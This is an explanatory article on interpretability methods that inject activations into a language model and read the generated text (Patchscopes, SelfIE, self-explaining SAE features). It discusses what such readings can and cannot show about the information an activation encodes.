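# Checking what an injected activation encodes by reading the model's output

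## Injected activations and the question of what they encode

A large language model converts text into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) and transforms them step by step to predict the next piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these internal steps. In one of their newer techniques, a researcher injects a vector into a running model, asks the model to define or describe it, and treats the generated text as evidence of what the vector encodes. The technique can work without labelled data and gives results in plain language. However, a model can write a fluent definition whether or not the vector contained one, so the text alone does not show where its content came from.

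### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) explains that an embedding table gives each token a starting vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest version of GPT-2. In that version, the vector then passes through 48 layers, each of which changes it.

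A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at one token can take in material from earlier tokens. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

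$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_m + \mathrm{MLP}_m\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's embedding and $\mathrm{Attn}_m$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_m$ are the contributions of the two parts of layer m. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that information, once added, stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. The stream is also wide, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, so it can carry many kinds of information side by side.

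An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a text. It depends on the earlier words in the text as well as the token itself. In "Her friends stood in a circle" and "The compass drew a circle", the last token starts from the same embedding, but attention adds different information from the earlier words, so the two vectors diverge over successive layers.

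### Replacing an activation and adding to it

To inject a vector is to change an activation in the middle of a run and let the model carry on from there. In the replacement form, a researcher runs the studied model on a source prompt and records the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ at position i and layer ℓ. A second run then starts on an inspection prompt, which contains a placeholder such as "X" at position j. When the computation reaches layer k, the researcher overwrites the placeholder's activation:

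$$\bar h_j^{\,k} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

This notation simplifies the symbols used in *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), a general framework for reading activations in this way. The function f is often the identity, so the vector goes in unchanged. When one model produces the activation and another describes it, f can be a learned mapping between their vector spaces.

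In the addition form the placeholder's own activation stays, and the researcher adds a vector v to it:

$$\tilde h_j^{\,k} = h_j^{\,k} + \alpha v$$

The multiplier α sets the injection strength. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so later layers receive αv in the same form as any other contribution. The effect of αv on those layers depends partly on its length relative to that of the existing activation.

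Replacement seems cleaner, since it discards the activation that the inspection prompt had produced at the placeholder by layer k. It still leaves a trace of the original "X", because later tokens have already drawn on it in the layers below k. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, warn of "placeholder contamination" and advise, as a rule of thumb, choosing a position late in the prompt.

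Researchers inject several kinds of vector:

- A hidden state copied from a source prompt. The model computed this vector itself, and it contains everything that the model had gathered at that point: the word, its grammatical role, the topic of the sentence, a guess at the next token.
- A concept vector, usually the activation for one concept minus the average activation for many others. The subtraction is meant to cancel what all words share and to leave what is particular to "circle". Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected representations of known concepts, and Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, add concept vectors to the residual stream.
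- An SAE feature. A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the raw numbers hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, in the hope, as Google PAIR explain it, of separating these mixed signals. A researcher can then inject one of the directions alone.
- An edited token embedding. Here the researcher alters the starting vector of a token before the first layer runs. The method in *Self-explaining SAE features* normally replaces the residual stream at layer 2, but its authors report that replacing the input embedding works as well.

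A copied state is a vector that the model produced while processing text, whereas a concept vector, an SAE feature or an edited embedding may be one that no text would produce. Barez and colleagues note that even a copied state, when inserted into a different prompt, can push the model outside its normal range of internal states, and the output may then distort or lose part of the original information.

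### Labels, token lists and free text

Two older methods read a vector without asking for a description. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations with known labels. To test whether activations carry the property "round", they would collect activations at words such as "circle", "ball", "square" and "brick", label them, and fit a function that predicts the label from the vector. High accuracy on new words means the label is predictable from the activations. A flexible probe can also score well by exploiting accidents in the data, so Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers also train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score. Barez and colleagues count this baseline among the standards of good probing work.

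The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies an intermediate activation h by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the table that the model applies after its last layer to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U h$$

The logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist, lists the tokens with the highest scores. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the middle layers often yield reasonable guesses at the next token, that very early layers can yield nonsense, and that the lists almost never resemble the input token. Applied at "circle", the lens may therefore rank words that tend to follow "circle" above words that describe a circle. nostalgebraist also cautioned that activations probably hold other information that token scores cannot show.

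Ghandeharioun and colleagues object that a probe can only choose among classes fixed in advance, that projection onto the vocabulary is less accurate in early layers, and that both methods return probabilities or single tokens rather than explanations. For example, a list with "points", "distance" and "centre" near the top could describe a circle, an orbit or a dartboard, because it doesn't state how these words are related, as the sentence "all points at the same distance from a centre" does.

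This gain in expressiveness makes it harder to tell where the content came from. Barez and colleagues point out that the more complex a probe is, the harder it is to tell whether a property was in the representation or the probe computed it from something else. A verbalizer, the model that turns an injected activation into text, is far more complex than any ordinary probe, and it has already learned the definition of a circle in training.

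### What "encodes" can mean

"The vector encodes X" can mean three different things. The weakest is that X can be recovered from the vector. Probes test this, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that they measure whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model makes causal use of it. The claim is also incomplete unless it specifies who or what recovers X. If a vector identifies only the word "circle", only a reader who already knows geometry can recover the equal-distance property from it. "A linear probe can recover X" and "a language model can recover X" are therefore very different findings.

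A stronger claim is that the model uses X in its own computation. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov's review of the method, describes the implications of good probing performance as much less obvious than they may seem. In the experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task, and models encoded such properties even when the task did not require them. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use.

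To test for use, a researcher has to intervene. In amnesic probing, one such test, a linear probe first finds a direction w for the property, and the researcher then removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\, w$$

If removing information about a property makes the model worse at tasks that need that property, the information probably mattered. Barez and colleagues explain that an unchanged result does not prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, and that a removal that takes out more than intended can lower performance because of the other information lost. A complementary test copies only the part of an activation along the probe's direction from one input to another and checks whether the output shifts accordingly.

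The remaining claim is that injecting the vector makes the model produce text about X. This claim is about the combined effect of the vector, the inspection prompt and all the layers above the injection point. Barez and colleagues note that in steering, where vectors are added to change a model's behaviour, a vector can produce the intended behaviour by disturbing several features at once or by an unintended route through the network. The same difficulty applies here. This claim and the one about use can also each be true without the other. A vector may lead to text about circles in an inspection prompt even if the model did not use that information in the source prompt, and a model may use information that no inspection prompt brings out in words. A decoded definition is direct evidence only that injecting the vector into that prompt led to the text, and even this requires a comparison with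 what the same prompt produces without the vector.

### The circle vector and four explanations

In an invented example, the source prompt is "On the board she drew a circle", and a researcher copies the activation at "circle" from a middle layer. The inspection prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X". The researcher replaces the activation at "X" with the copied one, and the model writes "all points at the same distance from a centre". This is the kind of output the method produces when it appears to work.

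The vector may hold the defining property of a circle. While processing the source prompt, the model may have added a representation of equal distance from a centre to the residual stream, which the later layers of the second run then turned into words. This is the interpretation that makes the method attractive, because the text would then describe something the studied model had computed about circles by that layer.

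The vector may instead hold only the identity of the word, with the model retrieving the definition after the injection. The output would be the same as if the researcher had typed "circle" in place of "X". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Moving the vector to a new prompt cuts it off from the rest of the source prompt, but the computation after the injection can still add information, so the answer may include information that the vector did not store. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found in controlled experiments that descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the verbalizer rather than in the studied model.

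A vector that conveys only "shape" or "mathematics" might also be enough, because a model that has to define something may settle on one of the best-known definitions in geometry. The invented output is a slight hint of this, since it omits "in a plane" and so defines a sphere just as well. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report that large open-source models could detect that something had been injected even when they could not reliably identify what it was. The models' wrong guesses tended towards common, concrete words such as "apple". "Circle" is also fairly common and concrete, so a correct answer about it is weaker evidence than a correct answer about something obscure.

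Finally, the prompt alone may have produced the text. When a prompt is written as a dictionary entry, models write definitions even if the vector injected at the placeholder is random.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a single output cannot distinguish them. Swapping in the activation for "square" helps test some of them. If the prompt alone is responsible, the text should stay about the same, and if the signal is only "shape", the model may well keep describing circles. If the output changes to "four equal sides and four right angles", the vector carries at least enough information to tell one shape from another. The vector could still be storing either the property or the word, since both would produce the correct definition. Distinguishing these two requires a word that the studied model and the verbalizer associate with different properties, or a way to remove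 the property from the vector without removing the word's identity.

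## Turning a vector into a definition with a prompt

Researchers generated definitions from vectors before language models could write them on request. In *Definition Modeling*, Noraset, Liang and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, an older type of language model, to write a dictionary definition from a word's vector. The vectors came from word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. The researchers trained the network on about 146,000 dictionary entries for some 20,000 words and tested it on words whose definitions it had not seen. For "creek" it wrote "a narrow stream of water".

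Noraset and colleagues generated definitions to find out what the vectors captured. They checked 200 of the definitions by hand, found errors in 140, and attributed many of these errors to the vectors. For example, the network described a captain as "a person who is a member of a ship", perhaps because texts mention captains near ships and leave the role of leader implicit. As a control, they retrained the network with random vectors, though it still received the spelling of each word. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 48.6 to 100.4, so the word2vec vectors had clearly contributed. However, the output still looked like dictionary entries, such as "to make a loud noise" for "creek" and "of or pertaining to the middle" for "mathematical".

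*Mark my Word* (2019) argues that a system for evaluating word vectors must take each vector as given and not retrain it. According to *Semeval-2022 Task 1* (2022), systems could not be compared properly because researchers had rarely used comparable sets of vectors. In *Vec2Gloss*, Tseng, Ku and colleagues used context-dependent vectors from a transformer. Their decoder wrote a Chinese definition from a single vector for the target word, without seeing the rest of the sentence. However, they retrained the part of the model that produced the vector, so they were changing the vector as well as studying it. To measure which words in a definition depended on the vector, they replaced it with that of another word from the same lexical category, kept the preceding text, and recorded how far the probability of each next word fell. When the target word was an adverb, negations and prepositions in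 the definition depended on the vector more than action words did.

These systems all needed training on dictionary entries. A large language model's training data already includes many definitions, so a researcher can try to get a definition with a prompt instead.

### The Patchscopes procedure

In Patchscopes, four settings identify the activation under study: the source prompt S, the position i, the studied model M and the layer ℓ. Five more settings, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues call a quintuplet, determine how to read it:

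$$(T,\; j,\; f,\; M^*,\; k)$$

Here T is the inspection prompt, j the position of the placeholder, f a mapping function, M* the verbalizer and k the layer of the injection. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run M on S and record the activation $h_i^{\ell}$.
2. Apply f to the activation.
3. Run M* on T as far as layer k and replace the placeholder's activation with $f(h_i^{\ell})$.
4. Let M* continue from that layer on and generate text one token at a time.

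After step 3, the injected vector passes through the remaining layers at position j, and tokens after the placeholder can draw on it through attention. The verbalizer has no other access to the source prompt, so if it writes something specific to that prompt and hard to guess, the information must have come through that vector.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens as special cases

If k is the model's last layer, the model converts the injected vector directly into token scores. The wording of the inspection prompt then makes no difference, because no later attention step can combine the prompt with the vector. If f is also the identity, this procedure is the logit lens.

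The tuned lens also injects at the last layer but first applies a fitted mapping, $f(h^{\ell}) = A^{\ell} h^{\ell} + b^{\ell}$. In the version that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested, the matrix $A^{\ell}$ and the vector $b^{\ell}$ minimise

$$\sum_{s} \lVert A^{\ell} h_s^{\ell} + b^{\ell} - h_s^{L} \rVert^2$$

over a set of training texts s, where $h_s^{L}$ is the last-layer activation. The mapping thus learns to predict where the model's own computation would have taken the activation. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents an interpretability tool for non-experts, uses the logit lens partly because a fitted lens adds a step that the model does not perform.

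| Method | Mapping f | Injection layer k | Inspection prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | last | no effect |
| Tuned lens | fitted for each layer | last | no effect |
| Token identity | identity | same as source layer | examples of tokens repeated |
| Entity description | identity | same as source layer | examples of names with descriptions |
| Attribute extraction | identity | every layer in turn | a phrase such as "The largest city in x" |

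The last three methods can produce whole phrases because much of the network may still run after the injection. These later layers also give the verbalizer more chances to add content that the vector doesn't encode.

### Three prompts for the circle vector

Suppose the studied model has 40 layers, and a researcher copies the layer 15 activation at "circle" in "On the board she drew a circle". The researcher then injects it unchanged (f is the identity) at layer 15 of the same model, which serves as the verbalizer. The outputs in this example are invented.

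The first inspection prompt is designed to make the model repeat a word: "lamp → lamp; river → river; X →". The model processes this prompt up to layer 15, the researcher overwrites the activation at "X", and the remaining 25 layers run. Attention carries information from the injected vector to the final arrow, and the model writes "circle". Nothing in the prompt mentions shapes, so the vector very probably supplied the word. This would show that the model can recover the word from the activation, but not whether the activation encodes anything about geometry. If the model wrote a full stop instead, the activation might already have shifted towards predicting what comes after "circle" in the source prompt.

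If the model completes the second prompt, "The word X means", with "all points at the same distance from a centre", this would show that the vector is enough to lead this model to this definition, but not that the model had represented equal distance by layer 15. For comparison, the researcher can type "circle" in place of "X" and inject nothing. If the definition is the same, the word alone is enough to produce it. If the injected vector instead leads to "a round figure drawn on a board", the additional detail may come from the source sentence, though the researcher would have to rule out a disturbance from the injection itself.

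The third prompt, "The number of corners of X is", covers one attribute, and the model completes it with "zero". This answer is easier to mark right or wrong than a free definition, and the researcher can repeat the test with vectors for "triangle" and "square". Correct answers for all three would show that the vectors distinguish the shapes. The vectors need not encode the number of corners, because a model that has recovered "square" can supply "four" from what it learned in training.

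The test is stronger if the prompt elicits an attribute that the word does not determine. For example, the researcher could use the prompt "She drew the X on the" and compare the vectors at "circle" from "On the board she drew a circle" and "On the sand she drew a circle". The model could not infer the surface from general knowledge of circles, so if the output reliably changed from "board" to "sand", the vector would have to carry information from earlier in its sentence. That would be good evidence that the vector encodes context, but it would not show whether the vector contains the definition.

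### Predicting the next token and naming attributes

In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested several Patchscopes, first asking how early in the network an activation contains the model's eventual next-token prediction. They used LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, fitting the tuned lens on 10,000 text samples and evaluating on 2,000. The Patchscope used the repetition prompt, and they mainly measured how often its most likely token matched the model's final prediction for the source text. From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope outperformed both lenses in all four models, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, all the methods did poorly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

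The Patchscope has an advantage in this comparison because, after an injection at layer 18, it can still use every later layer to develop a prediction, while the lenses go directly to the output. The result shows that the model can often reach the same prediction from one activation without the original context, but not that the prediction was already complete in that activation.

The second experiment is closer to the question about corners. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took facts such as the largest city of the United States and found five Wikipedia passages that mention each fact's subject. They copied GPT-J's activation at the last token of the subject's name and injected it into a phrase such as "The largest city in x". They compared this method with a logistic regression probe. After filtering, 12 tasks with 1,453 data points remained.

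The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six tasks, significantly less accurate on one and about equal on the other five. Averaged over source layers, it correctly identified a country's currency in 51.0% of cases, against 17.7% for the probe, and a company's chief executive in 47.8%, against 5.0%. The probe was better at identifying an object's broader category, at 65.6% against 54.8%. In Hussein and colleagues' comparison of eight tasks, the Patchscope did better on seven in early source layers, but the probe did better on four in some later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that later activations shift towards predicting the next token, which makes an attribute harder to extract.

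These figures overstate the difference between the methods. The Patchscope counted as correct if an injection at any layer of the verbalizer produced the answer within 20 tokens, which gave it many attempts, whereas the probe had to rank the answer first. The probe could also choose only among answers in its training set, and six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. In a supplementary comparison, the probe scored zero on naming capital cities, while the Patchscope reached 61.6%. Each country has its own capital, so the correct answer was probably missing from the probe's training examples. A low score for this reason is poor evidence that the activation lacked the information.

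The choice of test items is a more serious problem for determining what the vector held. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J could already complete from an ordinary text prompt. A vector that conveyed only "United States" would therefore have been enough, because the model could supply "New York City" itself. They accept that success does not mean the vector explicitly encodes the attribute.

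### Reading a name layer by layer

Another experiment followed a name through the early layers. The inspection prompt listed Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with a short description of each, and ended with the placeholder "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on "Alexander the Great", copied the activation at the last token from each layer, and injected it at the same layer of the second run. The model continued the list as follows:

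| Layer | Generated text | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Britain: Country in the European Union" | Great Britain |
| 2 | "Wall Street Crash of 1929: Financial crisis in the United States" | the Great Depression |
| 3 | "Wall Street Bubble: The Great Depression" | the Great Depression |
| 4 | "Wall Street: Wall Street in New York City" | Wall Street, related to the Depression |
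| 5 | a description of an ancient Greek ruler | Alexander the Great |

The layer 5 description is informative because the source token is only "Great", so the model must have used the earlier words to identify Alexander. The earlier rows need more caution because at layer 1 the activation may contain little beyond the word "Great", which the verbalizer then completes as the familiar phrase "Great Britain". That output does not show that the model represented Great Britain while processing Alexander's name.

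For a broader test, the researchers decoded the 200 most popular and 200 least popular names in a question-answering dataset, using the first ten layers of Vicuna 13B. They scored each description by its word overlap with Wikipedia's. Scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and they were much lower for rare names. The fall may not mean that the activations lost information. With "Paris Hilton", the model correctly described a television personality at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 it showed placeholder contamination, describing the original "x" with phrases such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept".

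The verbalizer can also be a larger model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted linear mappings with an added constant between the layers of two models from the same family, then injected the smaller model's activations into the larger one. With the best layer combinations, the next-token prediction matched the original in about 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Using Vicuna 13B to read Vicuna 7B's activations generally gave descriptions closer to Wikipedia, for both popular and rare names. There was no similar benefit with Pythia, where the larger model was worse at describing names even from its own activations.

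A description that matches Wikipedia more closely is not necessarily a more accurate reading of Vicuna 7B. If an activation conveys a name and the 13B model has learned more facts about that person, the description will improve without revealing anything more about the 7B model. In the circle example, a larger verbalizer might add "in a plane" to the definition only because it has learned geometry better.

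### Repairing two-step questions

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used injection to change a model's answers to questions that require two facts, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. A model may correctly state that Microsoft created it and that Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, yet fail on the combined question. They ran the model on "the company that created Visual Basic Script" separately, copied the activation at the last token, and injected it at the "of" in "The current CEO of".

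The test used the 46 of 1,104 generated two-step questions for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. The model answered 19.57% of them (9 questions) without help, 35.71% with the added instruction to think step by step, and 50% (23 questions) with the injection. The 35.71% figure does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 46.

The comparison was again uneven. An injection counted as a success if any combination of source and target layer gave the answer, and a 40-layer model such as Vicuna 13B has 1,600 combinations. The step-by-step prompt had one attempt and only 20 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, and they relied on knowing in advance where to divide each question. *Auto-Patching* (2025) later tried to automate that step.

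The word "Microsoft" does not appear in the source phrase, so a correct answer suggests that the activation held more than the identity of the phrase's last token. But the model may not have reached "Microsoft" before the researchers copied the vector. The activation may have held a representation of "creator of Visual Basic Script", and the layers after the injection may have completed both steps.

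### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at the same time. Their inspection prompt is a chat in which the user's message is a placeholder repeated five times, and the model continues a reply that begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They replace all five placeholder activations with the vector under study, again at every step of generation. In their main experiments with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they inject at layer 3, whichever layer the activation came from. This assumes that different layers represent information similarly enough, a hypothesis Chen and colleagues base on the residual stream.

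They also give a score for separating the vector's contribution from ordinary continuation. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have supplied only "Mount Everest". For each generated token $w_t$ they calculate

$$r_t = P(w_t \mid I, w_{<t}, h) - P(w_t \mid I, w_{<t})$$

where I is the inspection prompt, $w_{<t}$ is the text generated so far and h is the injected activation. The second probability comes from the same prompt and text without the injection.

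The score measures how much the injection changes each word's probability, given the text before it. In a made-up example using the circle definition, "points" has a probability of 0.60 with the vector and 0.02 without it, a score of 0.58. This high score doesn't show that the vector contained a definition, because a vector that conveyed only the word "circle" would also make "points" more likely. Near the end, after "all points at the same distance from a", the word "centre" has a probability of 0.95 with the vector and 0.90 without it, a score of only 0.05. The vector may still contain information about the centre, since the preceding words make "centre" likely in both runs.

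Chen and colleagues' main quantitative test addresses the problem of background knowledge better than the attribute experiment with GPT-J. They used TextWorld, a text-game generator, to write passages in which an object has a particular state, such as a closed wooden door. They then copied the activation at a mention of the object after the passage and asked the model to choose between two states, such as "closed" and "open". The word "door" doesn't indicate which state is correct, and they built the data so that a probe given only the object or only the passage could do no better than guess.

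On 3,400 test samples, SelfIE chose the correct state in roughly 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the source layer, about as well as a linear probe with 100 training examples. This is good evidence that the activations contain information from the passage. But guessing between the two options would be right about 50% of the time, so the readings were far from fully reliable. The test also gives little evidence about the accuracy of free descriptions, because SelfIE only had to choose between two supplied answers.

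The choice of verbalizer also affected the result. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2-Chat were less accurate than the 70B version, but they also more often gave an answer that was not one of the two options. This happened in 27.17% of cases for the 7B model, 17.68% for the 13B model and 3.84% for the 70B model. When Chen and colleagues excluded those answers, all three models were about equally accurate, so much of the apparent difference came from failures to follow the instruction and not from missing information in the activations.

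Chen and colleagues also used free descriptions to choose edits to the model. In one test, the user told the model to treat humans as more important than aliens, and the model did so in all 100 unseen scenarios. The researchers then used decoded descriptions to select a pair of activations, and adjusted layer 6 to produce an activation with a meaning related to equality. After this edit, the model gave both groups equal priority in 96% of the scenarios. When the researchers chose the activations at random, the model still put humans first in 95%. This control suggests that the descriptions helped find activations with the intended effect, but it does not confirm every detail in the descriptions.

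Other examples in the work have no comparable check. When the model invented a profession for a fictitious person named McQueen, the decoded text suggested a chain of associations from "McDonald" to Scotland, then to a doctor named McLean, then to a researcher in psychiatry. The sequence is plausible, but many others might be too, and there was no independent record of the intermediate steps.

### Information added after the injection

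Later layers can add information, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude from a successful reading only that the content "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation". A successful reading of the circle vector therefore supports the claim that this model can produce the definition from this activation with this prompt, but not that layer 15 contains the definition.

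Later work sometimes makes the stronger claim that the output is an interpretation of the knowledge encoded in the source activation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) makes this claim using a very similar entity-description prompt to study two-step questions. It repeats the injection three times for each question and combines the results. This can reduce the effect of chance variation in the generated text, but it cannot separate what the activation contributes from what the later layers contribute, because those layers can add the same information every time.

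A failed reading is also inconclusive. The smaller LLaMA models often failed to answer in the required form even though their activations held usable information. Barez and colleagues find some loss of information unsurprising, because an ordinary language model isn't trained to turn activations into text. *Superscopes* (2025) tries to recover weak content by amplifying it before injection, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tunes the verbalizer for the task. Either approach may bring out information that a plain Patchscope misses, but the layers after the injection can still add to the answer.

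## How injection strength, layer and wording change the definition

The definition a model writes for an injected vector can change with the vector's length, the injection layer and the wording of the inspection prompt. In an invented example, a researcher rescales the circle vector to three lengths and injects each version into the same prompt. The weakest injection makes the model write "a small wooden boat", the middle one "all points at the same distance from a centre", and the strongest "a word used to refer to something". All three outputs are fluent, so a researcher who tried only one length would have no sign that other lengths produce different definitions.

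### Weak and strong injections

*Self-explaining SAE features* documents this problem in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. In 2024, Kharlapenko, Nanda and colleagues asked the model "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and began its answer with "The meaning of the word 'X' is". At layer 2, they replaced the activation at each "X" with the direction of a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), multiplied by strengths from 0 to 200. They took this direction from the SAE's decoder, which converts features back into an activation.

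At low strengths, the model often gave many contradictory explanations for the same feature. At high strengths, it tended to write definitions that would fit almost anything, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best strength was in between and varied by feature.

The length of the injected vector αv matters because later layers keep adding to the residual stream. Models such as Gemma also rescale an activation to a standard length before each part of a layer processes it, so the vector's effect depends on its share of the total. If α is small, later contributions, some of them from the rest of the prompt, soon outweigh the vector. If α is very large, later layers can barely change the total, and the vector passes through the network almost unprocessed. This explains why the signal is lost at low strengths, but not why the model falls back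 on generic definitions at high strengths.

Both extremes can push the model outside its normal range of internal states, which Barez and colleagues describe as the out-of-distribution problem. Injecting a single SAE feature is especially likely to cause this, because a natural activation combines many features. A reader of the 2024 study suggested starting by matching the injected vector's length to the average length of the other activations in the prompt.

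### Two measures for choosing a strength

Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to select a strength without reading every output. Their first measure, self-similarity, tests whether the feature's direction has reached the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. It is the cosine similarity between the feature v and the activation $h_{\mathrm{last}}^{16}$ at the last prompt token in layer 16:

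$$s(\alpha) = \frac{h_{\mathrm{last}}^{16}(\alpha) \cdot v}{\lVert h_{\mathrm{last}}^{16}(\alpha) \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If a feature's self-similarity stays low at every strength, the method often can't explain that feature. However, self-similarity keeps rising beyond the best strength, even after the answers become generic, so its highest value does not identify the best definition.

The second measure is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token t of its answer, given the inspection prompt T and the injected vector:

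$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_t P(t \mid T, \alpha v)\,\log P(t \mid T, \alpha v)$$

Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. With base-2 logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 and eight give an entropy of 3. In Gemma 2B, entropy tended to rise at high strengths and often had a local minimum at strengths between 30 and 50, which frequently coincided with the best explanation. The overall minimum was usually at a lower strength and sometimes at 0, where the injected vector has no content. Low entropy on the first word can therefore have causes unrelated to the feature.

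The researchers combined the two measures after normalising each one, since their ranges differ:

$$C(\alpha) = \lambda\,\hat s(\alpha) - (1-\lambda)\,\hat H(\alpha)$$

The weight λ, which the researchers did not tune extensively, sets the balance between self-similarity and entropy in the combined score. This score placed the best injection strength among its top three choices much more often than either measure did alone. It still went wrong when the curves had random spikes, when self-similarity kept climbing, or when entropy peaked early.

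*Self-explaining SAE features* also proposes using peak self-similarity to detect failures, with values above about 0.01 generally indicating success. This threshold is very low, since two random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. A value of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that the feature reached the end of the prompt. The researchers found errors in both directions. One feature had low self-similarity although the outputs captured some of its meaning, and another had high self-similarity although the outputs were wrong. They also found that average values differ between layers, so each layer needs its own threshold.

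### Agreement with automatic labels

The usual way to label an SAE feature is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a large language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, publishes such automatic labels. Kharlapenko and colleagues took half of the layer 6 features of Gemma 2B, generated 32 explanations for each at injection strengths from 0 to 200, and excluded cases with low peak self-similarity. They then had Llama 70B judge whether the explanations agreed with the automatic labels.

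Agreement was about 51% with all 32 explanations and about 54% with only the three of them that had the highest combined scores. The small rise suggests that the other 29 mostly made the comparison harder for the judging model. Both figures exclude the cases that the researchers expected to fail.

Automatic labels can also be wrong. The Neuronpedia labels came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that had seen only a few texts per feature. The researchers therefore randomly sampled 100 cases in which Llama 70B had found that the label disagreed with all 32 explanations. They judged these cases by hand twice, first accepting any explanation that conveyed the concept's broader meaning, and then applying a stricter standard that left less room for interpretation.

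| Judgement | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the automatic label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the correct self-explanation is not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Across all rows, self-explanation was correct in 68 cases and the automatic label in 44 under the lenient reading. Under the strict reading, the totals were 59 and 60. The apparent advantage of self-explanation therefore depends on counting a broad meaning as correct. In at least 35 of the 100 cases, both explanations were correct and Llama 70B had wrongly marked them as disagreeing, so the true rate of agreement may be well above 51%. But the researchers did not check the pairs that Llama 70B had marked as agreeing, some of which it may have marked wrongly.

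They also had no independent record of what each feature represents. In reply to a question, one of them said they had instead used their own judgement, based on texts that activated the feature to different degrees, and called this substitute "potentially very inaccurate". The questioner had seen features that seemed to respond to a particular word but responded to only some of its occurrences, with no pattern he could find.

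### Correct meanings that miss the word

The two readings differ for features such as number 11866, which responds most strongly to the word "compile" and weakly to some synonyms. The automatic label identified the word, while Gemma 2B's explanation gave its meaning. A researcher who read only that explanation might expect the feature to respond just as strongly to "assemble" or "gather".

A feature for the letters "Char" at the start of a word caused a worse failure. The model wrote definitions about giving, apparently from "charity", and about something beautiful or pleasant, apparently from "charming". Each definition described a word that begins with "Char", but no reader could have worked out the spelling pattern from them. Asking for a meaning assumes that the vector has one. If a feature responded to "circ" in "circle", "circus" and "circuit", the same prompt might produce "a round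 shape", which would look correct if the researcher tested it only on "circle".

The researchers therefore tried another prompt that told the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written and supplied the first three repetitions. This prompt recovered token patterns to some extent, including for the "Char" feature. Its failures were also easier to recognise, because the model usually produced a blank or copied the word "repeat" from the instruction, whereas the definition prompt would have produced a plausible sentence.

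### The placeholder, the wording and the layer

A commenter on the study noticed that explanations at high strengths drifted towards letters and characters, and concluded that the model was describing the placeholder "X" as a letter of the alphabet. Hussein and colleagues warn of this placeholder contamination, and an injection at layer 2 is late enough to allow it. The commenter shortened the prompt and replaced "X" with a special token that stands for unknown text. He judged the results much clearer but did not score them systematically.

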